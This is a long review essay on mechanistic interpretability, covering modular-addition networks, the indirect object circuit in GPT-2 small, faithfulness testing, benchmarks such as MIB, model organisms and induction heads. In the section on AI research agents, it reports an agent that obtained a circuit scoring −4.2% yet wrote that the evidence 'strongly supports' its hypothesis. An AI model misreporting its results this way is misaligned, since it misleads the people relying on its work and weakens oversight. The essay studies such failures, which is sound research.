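| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
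| Coset explanation (Stander and colleagues) | 0% | not reported |
| Combined explanation (Wu and colleagues) | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average is 50.4% because the combined explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. Many of the networks where it failed did not fit the explanation, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. The zero for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and someone else's choices might have given a better guarantee.

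They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm as described, and the effects were in the same direction as before. Interventions like these can refute an explanation, but results that match its predictions are only weak evidence for it.

The two accounts of group networks describe the individual neurons at different levels, and the patterns they report there are compatible. They disagree about whether the network actually multiplies matrices. On that point the later work supports Stander's team, since Chughtai and colleagues never explained how the neurons would carry out the multiplication.

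### AlgZoo and a stricter standard

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has released a set of even smaller networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest model that the center's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. The next one they spent substantial effort on has 432, and they did not manage to understand it fully.

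That model is a recurrent network, which reads a list one number at a time and updates a small internal memory after each. It has 16 neurons and handles lists of ten numbers. It has 432 parameters, of which 16 are weights for reading the input, 256 (16 × 16) are for updating the memory and 160 (16 × 10) are for producing the answer. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues described as fully reverse engineered has more than 200,000 parameters, judging by its published dimensions. Size is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The standard of explanation also differs between the two.

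For Hilton, explaining a network means estimating how well it performs by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. If a network has to choose among ten answers, a crude estimate would be that it is right 10% of the time. A better explanation should give a closer estimate. There are two ways to judge one:

- **Against sampling.** With the same amount of computation, is the estimate at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs and counting its mistakes? For the 432-parameter model, Hilton would call even this a major research breakthrough.
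- **By the surprise left over.** Training selects one set of weights out of a vast number of possible ones, and the amount of selection can be measured in bits. An explanation counts as full understanding if the surprise remaining in the network's performance, plus any surprising calculations in the explanation itself, comes to no more bits than that.

By these standards, finding a circuit and showing that the network depends on it is only a first step. The standards are demanding, perhaps more so than most uses of interpretability require. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a model is hiding something may not need to predict its error rate from its weights. Hilton wrote during a dispute over how complete an understanding the field should aim for. The center has a research programme built on this idea of explanation.

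Hilton argues that the field invests too little in fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding extremely complex ones, but gives no figures for papers or money. This complaint is nearly the opposite of the one in the survey of 184 papers, that interpretability researchers stay with models that are too small. Both could be right if much of the work is on mid-sized models like GPT-2 small, which are too weak to resemble current systems and far too large for anyone to understand completely.

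### A case that corrected itself, chosen for its neat answer

The history of modular addition shows some of the benefits of model organisms. Zhong's team could change one feature of the network and observe the effect. Stander's team could rebuild another group's experiment and find that its conclusion did not hold, and Moisescu-Pareja's team could download a disputed network and re-examine it. If every group had picked its own task, the first explanation of each might have gone unchallenged. The disputes also produced lessons that apply elsewhere, including that researchers need to train many copies of a network and that interventions only weakly confirm an explanation.

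The task also has an unusually neat answer, which researchers openly acknowledge was part of its appeal. Stander and colleagues attribute the success of toy projects largely to the emergence of a distinct circuit that reflects the true nature of the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that other kinds of modular arithmetic are harder to analyse because not all of them have a known formula to look for. Zhong's team showed the same preference for neat answers within a single task when it set aside the non-circular networks. AlgZoo's task of finding the second-largest number is just as easy to state as modular addition but has not been analysed in the same way, which suggests how much a neat answer matters.

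These two readings are compatible. Researchers corrected their explanations of the case they had chosen, but those corrections could not show whether the case was typical. The literature has still kept growing. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues cite a dozen papers on networks trained on group tasks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how frequencies compete within each neuron during training, with the winner depending on the random starting weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) calls the task "a canonical setting" for grokking and examines why training finds waves, which earlier theory had assumed from the start. These questions are reasonable, but they are increasingly about modular addition itself.

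### Addition in large language models

The best argument that the effort was worthwhile comes from language models that nobody trained specifically to add. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that these models also represent numbers with waves. The MLP layers mainly use slow waves to estimate the size of the answer, while the attention layers mainly use fast ones to compute remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even. Models trained from scratch to add used only the slow waves and were less accurate, but starting them with embeddings from a pretrained language model restored their performance.

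In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, which combines circles with a straight line. This makes sense because ordinary addition does not wrap round at 113, so the models have to track size as well as remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark used interventions to show that the helix matters for addition and subtraction, and proposed that the models add by turning it, as in the Clock algorithm.

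*Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, summarises evidence that language models have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when a model reads a three-digit number as a single token. It also cites a finding that models from different families share wave-like representations of numbers, and that the accuracy of these waves predicts whether the arithmetic is right. These results need not conflict, because each circuit could use waves to represent its own digit.

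There is good evidence that both small and large networks represent numbers as waves, but weaker evidence that they use the same algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed the Clock for language models a few months before McCracken's team began to argue that small networks do not really use it. If that argument holds, it is worth running the same check on language models by looking directly at what their neurons receive.

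## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, from finding to test task

Researchers trained networks on modular addition, an artificial task, in order to study them. GPT-2 small learned to predict the next token in ordinary web text, so nobody arranged for it to contain a neat procedure. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) picked one thing the model does reliably and tried to explain it from input to output.

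The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject, so Wang and colleagues called the task indirect object identification. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects.

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Across 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, enough to make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and the right name beat the wrong one 99.3% of the time. But the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted an answer as right only if the name was the first word the model produced, and found 79.7% accuracy on their prompts. The usual measure makes the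 model look more reliable than it is because it ignores every word except the two names.

### How the circuit works

A person could solve the task in three steps: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), drop any name that appears twice, and give the remaining name. Wang and colleagues claim that a circuit of attention heads does much the same.

They found it by working backwards from the output. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, in 12 layers of 12. For each head, the researchers replaced its output with the value from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, which gives no clue to the answer. They let the change reach only one chosen part of the network, a technique they named path patching. This gave them the heads that directly affect the final scores, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. In the order in which the model runs, the circuit works like this:

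1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads do the same job by another route. They rely on previous token heads, which have already copied information about the first "John" to the token after it.
2. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pick up this information from the second "John". They make the heads in the next step attend less to "John".
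3. Name mover heads, also at "to", attend to the names in the sentence. Because of the previous step they attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested each of these roles separately. For example, they simulated a name mover head attending to a single name and found that the name was among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

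Two more classes of head make the circuit more complicated. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the right name, perhaps because this limits the penalty when the model is wrong. The researchers found the second class, backup name mover heads, by accident when they knocked out all the name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over. They suspect that the model has these backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

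The preprint of *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang and colleagues, counts 26 heads in seven classes, while the conference abstract counts 28. Twenty-six is almost a fifth of the model's heads, but the preprint gives a figure of 1.1% because it counts each head separately at each position in the sentence. The circuit contains no MLPs because the researchers chose to focus on attention. Knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer left the model unable to do the task, but the study does not explain what those MLPs contribute.

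### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps what such sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. They then judged the circuit by three criteria.

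On faithfulness, the match with the whole model, the circuit scored 87%, because its logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses. Removing the same heads from a complete circuit and from the model should affect both equally. If the model has another route that the researchers missed, the removal will hurt the model less than it hurts the circuit. There are too many sets of heads to try them all. Removing random sets, or whole classes of head, produced only small gaps between circuit and model. But a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, most of the original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes in no obvious pattern.

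Minimality is the criterion that every head in the circuit is needed. A head passes if removing it matters once some set of other heads has been removed. All the heads passed, but the threshold was low, since removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

A simpler circuit that leaves out two known classes of head, the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit. On faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would therefore count as the better explanation.

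### Changing the method of measurement

The 87% figure depends on how the researchers ran the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that anyone testing a circuit has to make, including what to replace, what to replace it with and at which positions in the text. It compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made the same choices.

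When they varied the choices for the indirect object circuit, some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit preferred the wrong name. Wang's team had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but had tested it by replacing whole heads. Replacing individual connections at the specified positions, which is closer to what the team claimed, gave a median score well over 100%. Scores were lower when they replaced values at every position, and also when they used values from a single other sentence instead of an average over many.

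A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentages are calculated. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, for an average of 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the same circuit with the second.

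The average also hides large differences between prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual examples. Some of the choices have no right answer because they define different tasks. Setting everything outside the circuit to zero removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must supply that as well as choose between the names. Replacing everything outside the circuit with averages keeps that information, which leaves the circuit the easier task of choosing between names.

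Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used statistical tests on six published circuits. Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: on random prompts, the circuit and the whole model should each outperform the other about half the time.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the performance of the whole model.
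- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one that the researchers added at random.

The indirect object circuit failed all three tests, and researchers could remove about 20% of its connections with little effect on its faithfulness. The other circuit from GPT-2 small, which judges whether one year is later than another, also failed all three, and about half of its connections were unnecessary.

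Although the circuit failed these tests, it was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Knocking it out also did more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because with one common replacement method, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. Shi and colleagues took this as a sign that damage is a poor measure of a circuit's quality. Their results suggest that Wang's team found a part of the model that matters for the task, but not its exact boundaries.

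### Prompts that should defeat the algorithm

The three-step account predicts that the model should struggle when both names appear twice, since removing every repeated name leaves no name to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John instead. Errors rose as predicted, but the model still preferred the correct name on most prompts, which the three steps cannot explain.

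In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit by itself on similar prompts and measured the logit difference.

| Names in the prompt | Whole model | Circuit alone | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
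| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain on prompts where the circuit's supposed algorithm should fail. This result came from the way the circuit was tested. In the original prompts only John appears twice, so the circuit includes the connections that carry information from the second "John" but not those from a second "Mary". Running the circuit alone cuts the connections it leaves out. The heads that detect repetition then receive information about only one repeated name, which is always the wrong answer, and the circuit suppresses it. In the whole model, these heads receive information about both names, and its prediction is less certain.

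Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuits that the model uses on the altered prompts. The circuits they found contained all 26 original heads, with ten extra connections for each additional mention of Mary, and recovered between 75% and 80% of the model's performance. One previous token head attends mainly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the right answer. Name order therefore seems to help determine which repeated name the model suppresses.

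The researchers describe this as surprisingly good generalisation. That description fits the heads, which kept their roles in sentences nobody had used to find them. The algorithm researchers usually associate with the circuit generalised less well, because it doesn't specify how to choose between two repeated names.

### One circuit or several

Work from 2026 suggests that a task may not have a single circuit. The right answer is the first name in some templates (Mary, John, John) and the second in others (John, Mary, John). Miller and colleagues had already noticed that the circuit's faithfulness was higher when the answer came second. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt that GPT-2 small answered correctly, and the circuits fell cleanly into two groups by name order. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability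 of Language Models* (2026) found roughly the same division, plus a separate group for prompts that name three people.

Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five of the open Pythia models, for a task in which the model copies a sequence of tokens. Circuits extracted using prompts made of common tokens contained different connections from those extracted using rare ones. But each circuit worked about as well on the other kinds of prompt, so the differences may not mean that the models handle rare tokens in a special way. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance.

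The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to switch between two rules that used different components, so they probably did not miss a difference between the copying circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a search method picks one of many equally good circuits, and they object to phrases such as "the IOI circuit" (IOI stands for indirect object identification), though they did not study that task. The two groups of circuits for the two name orders may use different mechanisms, or they may only look different, as the copying circuits seem to. Testing each group's circuits on the other group's prompts would help to decide.

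The size of the circuit also depends on whether the search is for a few heads that can control the answer or for every head that contributes to it. The first search gives a much smaller number. *The price of knowing how a network computes* intervened on all 16,384 combinations of 14 heads in GPT-2 small, using 2,048 pairs of prompts. Three heads were enough to reach the study's threshold of 0.9, although no single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466. Testing heads one at a time could therefore miss heads that have a large effect together.

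### From finding to yardstick

Other researchers used the circuit to test their methods. Finding it had taken a great deal of manual work, so the next step was to automate the search. Arthur Conmy, one of Wang's co-authors, led the development of ACDC, a program published in 2023. It goes through the model's connections one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. According to Shi and colleagues, Conmy's team judged the program by how well it identified which connections belonged to a set of published circuits, including the one for indirect objects. A faster method, attribution patching, was tested on the same circuits.

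*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark for interpretability methods, with four tasks. It includes indirect objects and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and two kinds of multiple-choice question because researchers had not studied those extensively. GPT-2 small is one of its four ordinary language models, along with Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

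GPT-2 small answers 92% of the benchmark's indirect object prompts correctly but no more than 10% of the questions in any other task, so the benchmark can use it only for indirect objects, the task it is known for. Llama 3.1 8B, a far more capable model, gets 71% on indirect objects, so accuracy on this task doesn't indicate general ability.

In one part of the benchmark, researchers look for where a network represents a particular concept. The first experiments there on indirect objects used only the heads that Wang's team had identified in GPT-2 small, so the earlier finding became part of the test setup.

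AI research agents have also been given the circuit to replicate. *The Story is Not the Science* describes MechEvalAgent, an AI system that checks interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. Its developers tried it on 30 pieces of research, ten of which were attempts by an AI agent to replicate established results, including the indirect object circuit and a circuit that GPT-2 uses to predict acronyms.

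In the indirect object replication, the agent's proposed circuit achieved −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that on average it preferred the wrong name. The agent still wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. MechEvalAgent flagged the contradiction, and its developers suggest that the agent may have remembered the published answer from its training data. If so, a famous result is a bad test of whether an AI system can do research, because the system can reach the right conclusion without the experiment. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) also includes the indirect object task, and lists the heads in the groups Wang's team gave them.

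### Scoring a method against a hand-found answer

Using the circuit as an answer key is circular. Researchers want automatic methods because finding circuits by hand is slow and unreliable, but they judge those methods by how well they match a circuit found by hand. Tests by Shi's team suggest that about a fifth of that circuit's connections are unnecessary. If so, a method would score higher by repeating the mistakes of Wang's team than by correctly leaving those connections out. Miller and colleagues add that even without such mistakes, the comparison can mislead if the method replaces activations differently from the researchers who found the circuit.

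In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the paper on the CircuitKIT software library, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran six search methods on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They compared each method's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 heads from the published circuit. They also measured faithfulness with patching, which replaces values outside the circuit with those from a contrasting prompt, and with ablation, which sets them to zero. A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit fully recovers the model's performance.

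| Search method | Published heads found, out of 15 | Faithfulness by patching | Faithfulness by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

EAP-GP found more of the published heads than any other method but did badly when the rest of the network was set to zero. CD-T found none of them but did well on both measures of faithfulness. Seth and colleagues partly attribute ACDC's low scores to their own set-up, which forced every method to return a circuit of the same size.

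CD-T ranked 12 MLPs among its top 15 components. Wang's team searched for its circuit only among attention heads, so the published circuit could not have included any MLPs, and choosing them was certain to lower CD-T's score. CD-T's ranking may be wrong for other reasons, but its zero in the first column is only weak evidence that it is wrong.

### Networks with built-in algorithms

One way to avoid the circularity is to test methods on a network whose algorithm is known for certain. Tracr turns a short piece of code into the weights of a small transformer, with no training. Researchers can then check whether a method finds the circuit they built in. Shi and colleagues included two Tracr networks among their six circuits, one that reverses a sequence and one that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. Both passed all three strict tests, so it is possible for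 a circuit to pass them.

Even here, the right answer can depend on how connections are removed. In the network that counts x's, one connection carries only information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero breaks the network, but replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, because the two are identical. Conmy's team had counted this connection as part of the true circuit, although the search methods it tested used replacement, so those methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuits to match the replacement method and let all three search methods work on individual connections, each method recovered both circuits perfectly.

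Tracr networks are also tiny and unusually tidy, so a method could do well on them and fail on a network that learned its own weights. As a compromise, Mueller and colleagues followed an earlier benchmark, InterpBench, and trained a network to perform the indirect object task with a circuit they had specified in advance. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked connections inside the circuit above those outside it. A perfect score is 1, guessing should average 0.5, and the best method scored 0.81.

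For ordinary models such as GPT-2 small, the benchmark measures how far a method's circuits differ in behaviour from the whole model, over a range of circuit sizes. It therefore does not need the published circuit as an answer key. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

| Method | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | Network with a known circuit (higher is better) |
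|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

On GPT-2 small, patching each connection individually was the best method in the benchmark, just ahead of EAP-IG-activations, which estimates the effects instead of measuring them. It was far behind on the same task in Qwen, and did worse than random choice on the network with a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this method because it is slow, which may explain part of the drop. Still, a researcher who had tested only GPT-2 small would have seen almost no difference between the two methods.

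### The streetlight objection

Wang and colleagues said they chose their task because it is linguistically meaningful and "admits an interpretable algorithm". All five worked at Redwood Research, which coined the phrase "streetlight interpretability". The task has a one-word answer, two main candidates and a rule that can be stated in three short steps. Much of what language models do probably follows no such rule. A model may complete a sentence by combining many weak associations, or by recalling something it memorised, and researchers who learn their methods on indirect objects may get little practice at explaining either.

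There are still good reasons to use the task. The original study was one of the first attempts to explain a complete behaviour in a real language model, so it made sense to choose an easy case. Wang and colleagues hoped that studying one narrow case in detail would reveal things that hold more widely, as studying model organisms does in biology. A broader, shallower study could easily have missed the backup heads, for example.

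A shared case also lets researchers compare methods. Miller's team found that seven circuit studies used seven different test procedures, so comparing their scores reveals little. Mueller's team fixed the prompts, the replacement values and the scoring, and could then rank the methods. Using a case that other people have already worked out also limits a researcher's freedom to choose favourable examples. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) tested a theory about how models respond to damage. It first used components that its own researchers had selected, then the indirect object circuit, because other people had settled the roles of that circuit's heads before the work began.

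These arguments support having a shared case, but they don't show that it should be this one or that there should be only one. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that studying the same tasks can lead researchers to improve their scores on a narrow set of examples without making real progress, so half of their tasks were new to interpretability. They also keep a private test set with names and objects absent from the public data. This protects against methods tuned to particular words, but not against methods tuned to this kind of sentence.

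There is some direct evidence that the standard case affects what researchers do next. Most search methods need pairs of prompts that differ in one crucial respect, such as which name is repeated. Anyone can download such pairs for indirect objects, but researchers have to write them for a new task. Seth and colleagues say that this has kept circuit discovery "largely confined to the canonical task set". Their own library is meant to solve this problem, so they have a reason to stress it. But their explanation is plausible, and the fruit fly had the same advantage over other lab organisms.

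CircuitKIT makes it easier to study tasks other than indirect object identification. It turns a user's own data into prompt pairs and comes with 16 built-in tasks, including questions about science, law and mathematics. Its developers also ran the indirect object task on models from six families, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. But the library still relies heavily on that task. Seven of its 13 search methods have so far been validated only on indirect objects in GPT-2 small. To test whether a circuit carries over to a related task, the library pairs the indirect object task with a version in which both names appear twice. Wang's team first wrote such prompts to make the model fail, as a test of whether the team's explanation was useful. CircuitKIT now includes them as a built-in task.

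## Whether mechanisms found in one model recur in others

The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small would interest few people if other language models completed sentences about Mary and John in an unrelated way. Biologists have the same worry about the fly and the worm, but common ancestry gives them a reason to expect findings to carry over. Even *E. coli* and the elephant, which Monod compared, share an ancestor. Different companies trained GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, each from its own random weights, so the two models have no common ancestor.

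### The argument from common descent

Levy and Currie (2015), in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, ask what justifies generalising from a few species to many. They first contrast model organisms with theoretical models, which work by analogy. Their example of a theoretical model comes from the First World War, when fishing in the Adriatic almost stopped and predatory fish became more common relative to their prey. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with equations for an imaginary sea, in which prey multiply until predators eat them and predators die off without prey. Fishing that removes both in proportion to their numbers favours the prey, so a pause in fishing favours the predators. Volterra had chosen every feature of the imaginary sea, so he could check which of them a real fishery shared.

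Biologists treat the fruit fly, whose heredity nobody designed, as a specimen of a wider group. Levy and Currie describe two justifications for generalising from the specimen to the group, one of which is circumstantial evidence. For example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used the giant nerve fibres of squid to work out how the movement of sodium and potassium produces a nerve impulse. Earlier experiments had shown that sodium and potassium had similar effects in frogs, crustaceans and other organisms, so Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that the detailed mechanism might be the same in those organisms too.

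The other justification is shared ancestry. No biologist has measured the metabolism of a living colossal squid, but two researchers estimated it from smaller squid in the same family, which probably inherited a similar metabolism from the same ancestor. Such inferences are safer for basic features, which evolution is less likely to change, and between close relatives. Martín-Villuendas describes biologists extending a result first to other species in the genus, then to other genera, and so on.

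A biologist can also examine the second species directly. Levy and Currie don't count this as an inference from the first species, which serves only as a guide to what to look for. They consider the argument from ancestry specific to biology. If they are right, interpretability researchers need another justification for generalizing from one model to others, or they have to examine every model separately.

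Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, make a different distinction, between model organisms and the many other species that biologists experiment on. They define an organism's representational target as the phenomenon researchers use it to study, and its representational scope as the range of other species to which they expect the results to apply. In work that uses frogs to learn how mammals breathe, breathing is the target and mammals are the scope. A model organism has an unusually broad scope, and its target is the whole organism, including its genetics, development and physiology. It also has a standard strain and a community that maintains shared stocks and databases. Ankeny and Leonelli observe that worm researchers form such a community, known as "worm people", but that pigeon researchers have no comparable one.

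On this account, GPT-2 small is only partly a model organism. It has a standard form, shared software and a broad intended scope, but researchers mostly use it to study one behaviour at a time, as they use the frog to study breathing. Researchers can only hope at first that a model organism's scope will be broad. Biologists began developing several of the standard species before they knew how many genes animals share. The fly and the worm then turned out to be highly specialised, with genes that often differ considerably from their mammalian counterparts.

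Philosophers disagree about how far an organism's general standing can support a particular claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes Lorenzo Sartori's view that researchers must justify each claim separately. That approach seems right for neural networks, where nobody has established a general rule.

### Possible substitutes for ancestry

Shared ancestry supports inferences from one species to another because both can inherit the same gene from a common ancestor. Separately trained language models are similar for other reasons: most are transformers, they learn from overlapping collections of text, and they are trained to predict the next token. They therefore face similar problems and have similar means of solving them, but mechanisms aren't copied from one model to another. A shared mechanism would resemble convergent evolution, as when birds and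 bats separately evolved wings. Convergent evolution can produce structures that serve the same function but are built differently, as bird and bat wings are.

Fine-tuned models are an exception. Their training starts from the weights of an existing model, so they inherit its mechanisms, and the argument from descent applies almost literally.

The universality hypothesis is the idea that separately trained networks converge. Olah's team explained in 2020 what depends on it, in a passage that Trott (2025) quotes at length in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. If the strongest form of the hypothesis were true, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for the same entries in every image network. If it were mostly false, they would have to study a handful of socially important models and "hope they stop changing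 every year". Olah's team also allowed for intermediate cases. The networks that Chughtai's team trained on group operations seemed to be one, since they shared a general method but differed in the details between random seeds. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (February 2026) still described the choice between strong and weak universality as unresolved.

The modular addition network, a toy model, is less like a wild specimen than like the yeast biologists bred for large size to study how multicellular life might begin. Levy and Currie class such experiments as theoretical modelling, because the biologists did not mean their results to apply especially to yeast or its relatives. By the same reasoning, researchers can extend a finding about modular addition to a language model only if they can show that the two networks are alike in the relevant respects.

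### How induction heads work

The most widely reported mechanism in language models is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again. Treating each word as one token, the mechanism works as follows:

1. In an early layer, a previous token head adds to each position some information about the word before it. The position of "Dursley" now also carries the information that "Mrs" came just before.
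2. At the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer searches for earlier positions that followed the word "Mrs". It finds "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" to the output, which raises its score as the next word.

The procedure works for any pair of words, including pairs that never occurred in training, but it can also mislead a model. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*) tested models on the opening of a Harry Potter book. Once induction heads had formed, the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

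Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in language models of every size. They defined in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text, and measured it by comparing the average error on the 50th and 500th tokens. They tested the proposal in 34 transformers, from one-layer networks to a model with 13 billion parameters.

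In every model with more than one layer, the improvement appeared suddenly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in error rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) and then stayed there, whatever the model's size. Induction heads formed in the same period. The one-layer models developed neither, as the theory predicts, because an induction head depends on the output of a head in an earlier layer.

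Olsson and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether this correlation reflected a causal link. In the first, they altered the architecture so that a head could use information about the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then did learn in context, and deeper models started sooner. In the second, they removed heads one at a time from small, fully trained models. In those without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

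They had no such removals for their largest models, and rated their own evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

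They had only about 15 training snapshots of each large model, and they trained every model only once. They also noted another possible explanation, that models learn at this stage to combine layers in general, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that contribute to in-context learning.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that copied random sequences also did more abstract things. One helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation should come next. Another worked on lists whose lines were labelled by type, such as 2 for a colour followed by an animal, and placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. These examples do not show how often a large model uses such heads for more than literal copying.

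*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports the missing experiment on larger models, which removed the 1% and 3% of heads that scored highest for matching earlier tokens. The paper concludes that induction heads are essential for learning from a few examples in the prompt. This is causal evidence at a larger scale, but for a different kind of in-context learning from the one Olsson and colleagues measured. Trott notes that researchers still debate how directly induction heads are involved.

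Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, so finding them in many models does not prove that they work the same way in each. GPT-2 seems to have a second method, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained cannot do this, because they do not store position in the vectors that pass between layers. A researcher who knew only GPT-2 could therefore correctly predict that other models have induction heads but be wrong about how they work.

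### The Pythia models across training and size

The most direct test of whether circuits recur comes from the Pythia models, which have saved copies from 154 points in training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and also measured the performance of models with up to 12 billion. They used four tasks that other researchers had already studied:

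- **Indirect objects:** preferring "Mary" to "John" in the usual sentence.
- **Gendered pronouns:** continuing "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he" rather than "she".
- **Greater than:** completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.
- **Subject-verb agreement:** following "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is".

At each training checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. Models of different sizes generally learned a task after a similar amount of training, and all but the smallest ended with about the same performance. The relevant attention heads also appeared at similar times. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, and name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

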